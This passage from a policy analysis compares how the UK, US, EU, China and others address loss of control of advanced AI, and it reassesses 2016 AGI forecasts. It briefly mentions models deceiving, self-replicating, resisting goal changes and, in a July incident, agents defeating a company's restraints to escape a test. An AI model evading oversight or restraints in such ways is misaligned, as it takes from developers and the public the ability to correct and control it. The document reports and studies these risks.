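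- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail nearly repeats the demand in the open letter of January 2015 that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It is also the hardest to meet. The AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). When the European Parliament demanded control "at all times" in 2017, it did not know how to guarantee it. Burnham had the same problem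 with much more capable systems.

Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, but he announced no law binding developers of advanced models. The bill he promised to pass deals with cybersecurity.

### The United States

American policy changed direction more sharply. The table compares what four federal texts include and omit about loss of control or catastrophe.

| Text | Included | Left out |
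|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report, March 2021 | Only people should authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and Russia and China should promise the same | Any duty on companies to keep advanced models under control |
| National AI research and development plan, May 2023 | The existential risk of AGI, including AGI that arises through self-modifying AI | Any rule for developers |
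| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Companies must report safety tests of the largest models, including tests for self-replication | Any power to stop a dangerous model |
| President Trump's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems | Any duty to report tests |

The 2021 commissioners worried more about falling behind China than about losing control of an AI system. They warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and advised caution about regulation, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Even so, their proposal on nuclear weapons was one of the few from any official body to address catastrophe from narrow AI.

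The research plans of 2016 and 2019 had discussed general AI and self-modifying software separately. The 2023 plan named AGI as a possible result of self-modification and called the risk existential.

Biden's executive order went beyond research by requiring companies, for the first time, to tell the federal government about risky AI models. In 2016 the White House had only asked them to volunteer what they knew. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control through deception.

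Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. His Action Plan opens with a race for global dominance in AI, but it also acknowledges that developers do not fully understand how their models work and calls for research on controlling them. Federal policy now treated loss of control roughly as the National Science and Technology Council had in 2016, as a problem for scientists that placed no obligations on companies. An executive order of December 2025 focused on challenging state AI laws.

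By September 2026 the Senate was working on a federal framework. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards and independent testing, citing that summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also found the country's testing and governance of advanced AI inadequate.

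### The European Union and China

The EU now has the most detailed rules on loss of control of any government in this comparison. Its tone changed before it adopted them. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, quoting a statement by researchers and company heads. Four years earlier, the Commission's expert group had addressed the subject only in a footnote, which many members thought unrealistic.

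The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how they can comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The causes it gives for loss of control include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

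Under the code, a company tests its model for such tendencies, decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and reports serious incidents. These duties apply to the model itself, so they avoid the white paper's difficulty with AI that belongs to no sector. But each company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. A company might choose a limit that its next model would pass, and regulators would have to dispute the limit as well as the test. Signing the code is voluntary, although the duties in the Act are mandatory.

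Chinese officials have also changed what they mean by control. In the State Council's 2017 plan, "controllable" AI meant a technology and an industry that the authorities could direct. The plan did not discuss AI escaping human control, beyond mentioning an undefined "robot alienation". In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control (失控) one of its principles.

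The framework is guidance without penalties, and most of it concerns more familiar problems such as data leaks and harmful content. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for monitoring AI risks and supervising safety. China has named the danger more clearly than the United States did in its 2025 plan, but it has not given developers duties as specific as the EU's.

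### Strategies that still leave it out

Germany has kept its strategy based on "weak" AI. In July 2025 the government set a new target for a tenth of economic output to depend on AI by 2030. Its national AI goals do not cover the risk of losing control of AI. This omission matters less than in 2018 because the EU's rules on advanced models now apply in Germany.

Russia has no such substitute. Putin revised the national strategy in February 2024 and kept the definition of strong AI. Russia still wants to build strong AI, but its strategy includes no specific plan for keeping it under human control. The targets for 2030 cover other matters, such as graduates, computing power and public trust.

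India, by contrast, listed loss of control among the risks in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025. In 2018, NITI Aayog had said that machines might never surpass people.

### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

Researchers had given the White House three signs that general AI might be approaching. Two have clearly appeared.

One change was that a single method replaced several. In 2016, engineers built separate systems for translation, image recognition and games. As of December 2026, they train one large neural network on text, images and computer code, then improve it by rewarding good answers, and use it for all these tasks and many more.

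The other was transfer between tasks, such as from translating one pair of languages to translating another or writing poetry. Ordinary chatbots do all of this, and users no longer find it remarkable. They also take on tasks they weren't separately trained for when a user describes what they want.

The remaining sign, a system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, has appeared for work on a computer. The strongest models plan and write software over many hours, analyse data, draft contracts and prove mathematical conjectures that had resisted people for decades. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall said that AI had advanced from tasks a toddler can do to beyond PhD level in about seven years. The researchers' own example, a robot that does all the routine housecleaning as well as a person, does not yet exist, although general-purpose models can now control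 robots. That gap is weak evidence about general AI, which the White House defined by cognitive tasks.

The White House's technical reason for seeing a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI was that each application needed its own methods. These developments also undermine that reason, because developers have since removed the need for separate methods.

Holdren and Smith's forecast that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years runs until 2036. Nobody can confirm it yet, but its plausibility can be reassessed. Suppose an official in 2016 took "very unlikely" to mean a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and thought these signs were three times as likely to appear by 2026 if general AI was coming by 2036 as if it was not. The signs would then raise the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. If they were nine times as likely, the chance would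 be 50 percent.

The absence of an agreed AGI after ten years, however, makes its arrival by 2036 less likely. The straight-line estimate from Müller and Bostrom's survey gives a 19 percent chance of AGI by 2026 and 41 percent by 2036. Someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived by 2026 would lower the 2036 figure to about 27 percent. That is still well above "very unlikely", even before counting progress since 2016.

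People still disagree about whether today's systems are AGI, partly because they use different tests. Tarassenko described a five-level scale by Google DeepMind that runs from matching an unskilled person to outperforming everyone. In January 2026 he placed general AI at the first level and expected the next generation of models to reach the second. He also mentioned Yann LeCun's view that superintelligence is a long way off and will not come from language models, because language is only a small part of intelligence.

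Much of the disagreement is about which abilities should count. A model judged by its best work can outperform specialists and still fail the standard the White House used, which required it to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. One serious gap is enough to fail that standard, so better results in mathematics will not settle an argument about gaps elsewhere.

The likelihood of catastrophe is more uncertain still. The House of Lords Library distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. They might stop supervising systems properly because decisions are too fast or because they trust the machine too much, or a system might actively work against them. In January 2026 the Library reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a serious risk. In the July incident, agents defeated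 one company's restraints. The campaigners who wrote to the Senate took such incidents as evidence of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", while Bareis, Ackerl and Heil found little support for the bold claims in papers on existential risk. An escape from a test shows that restraints can fail, but not how likely it is that a later failure would be irreversible.
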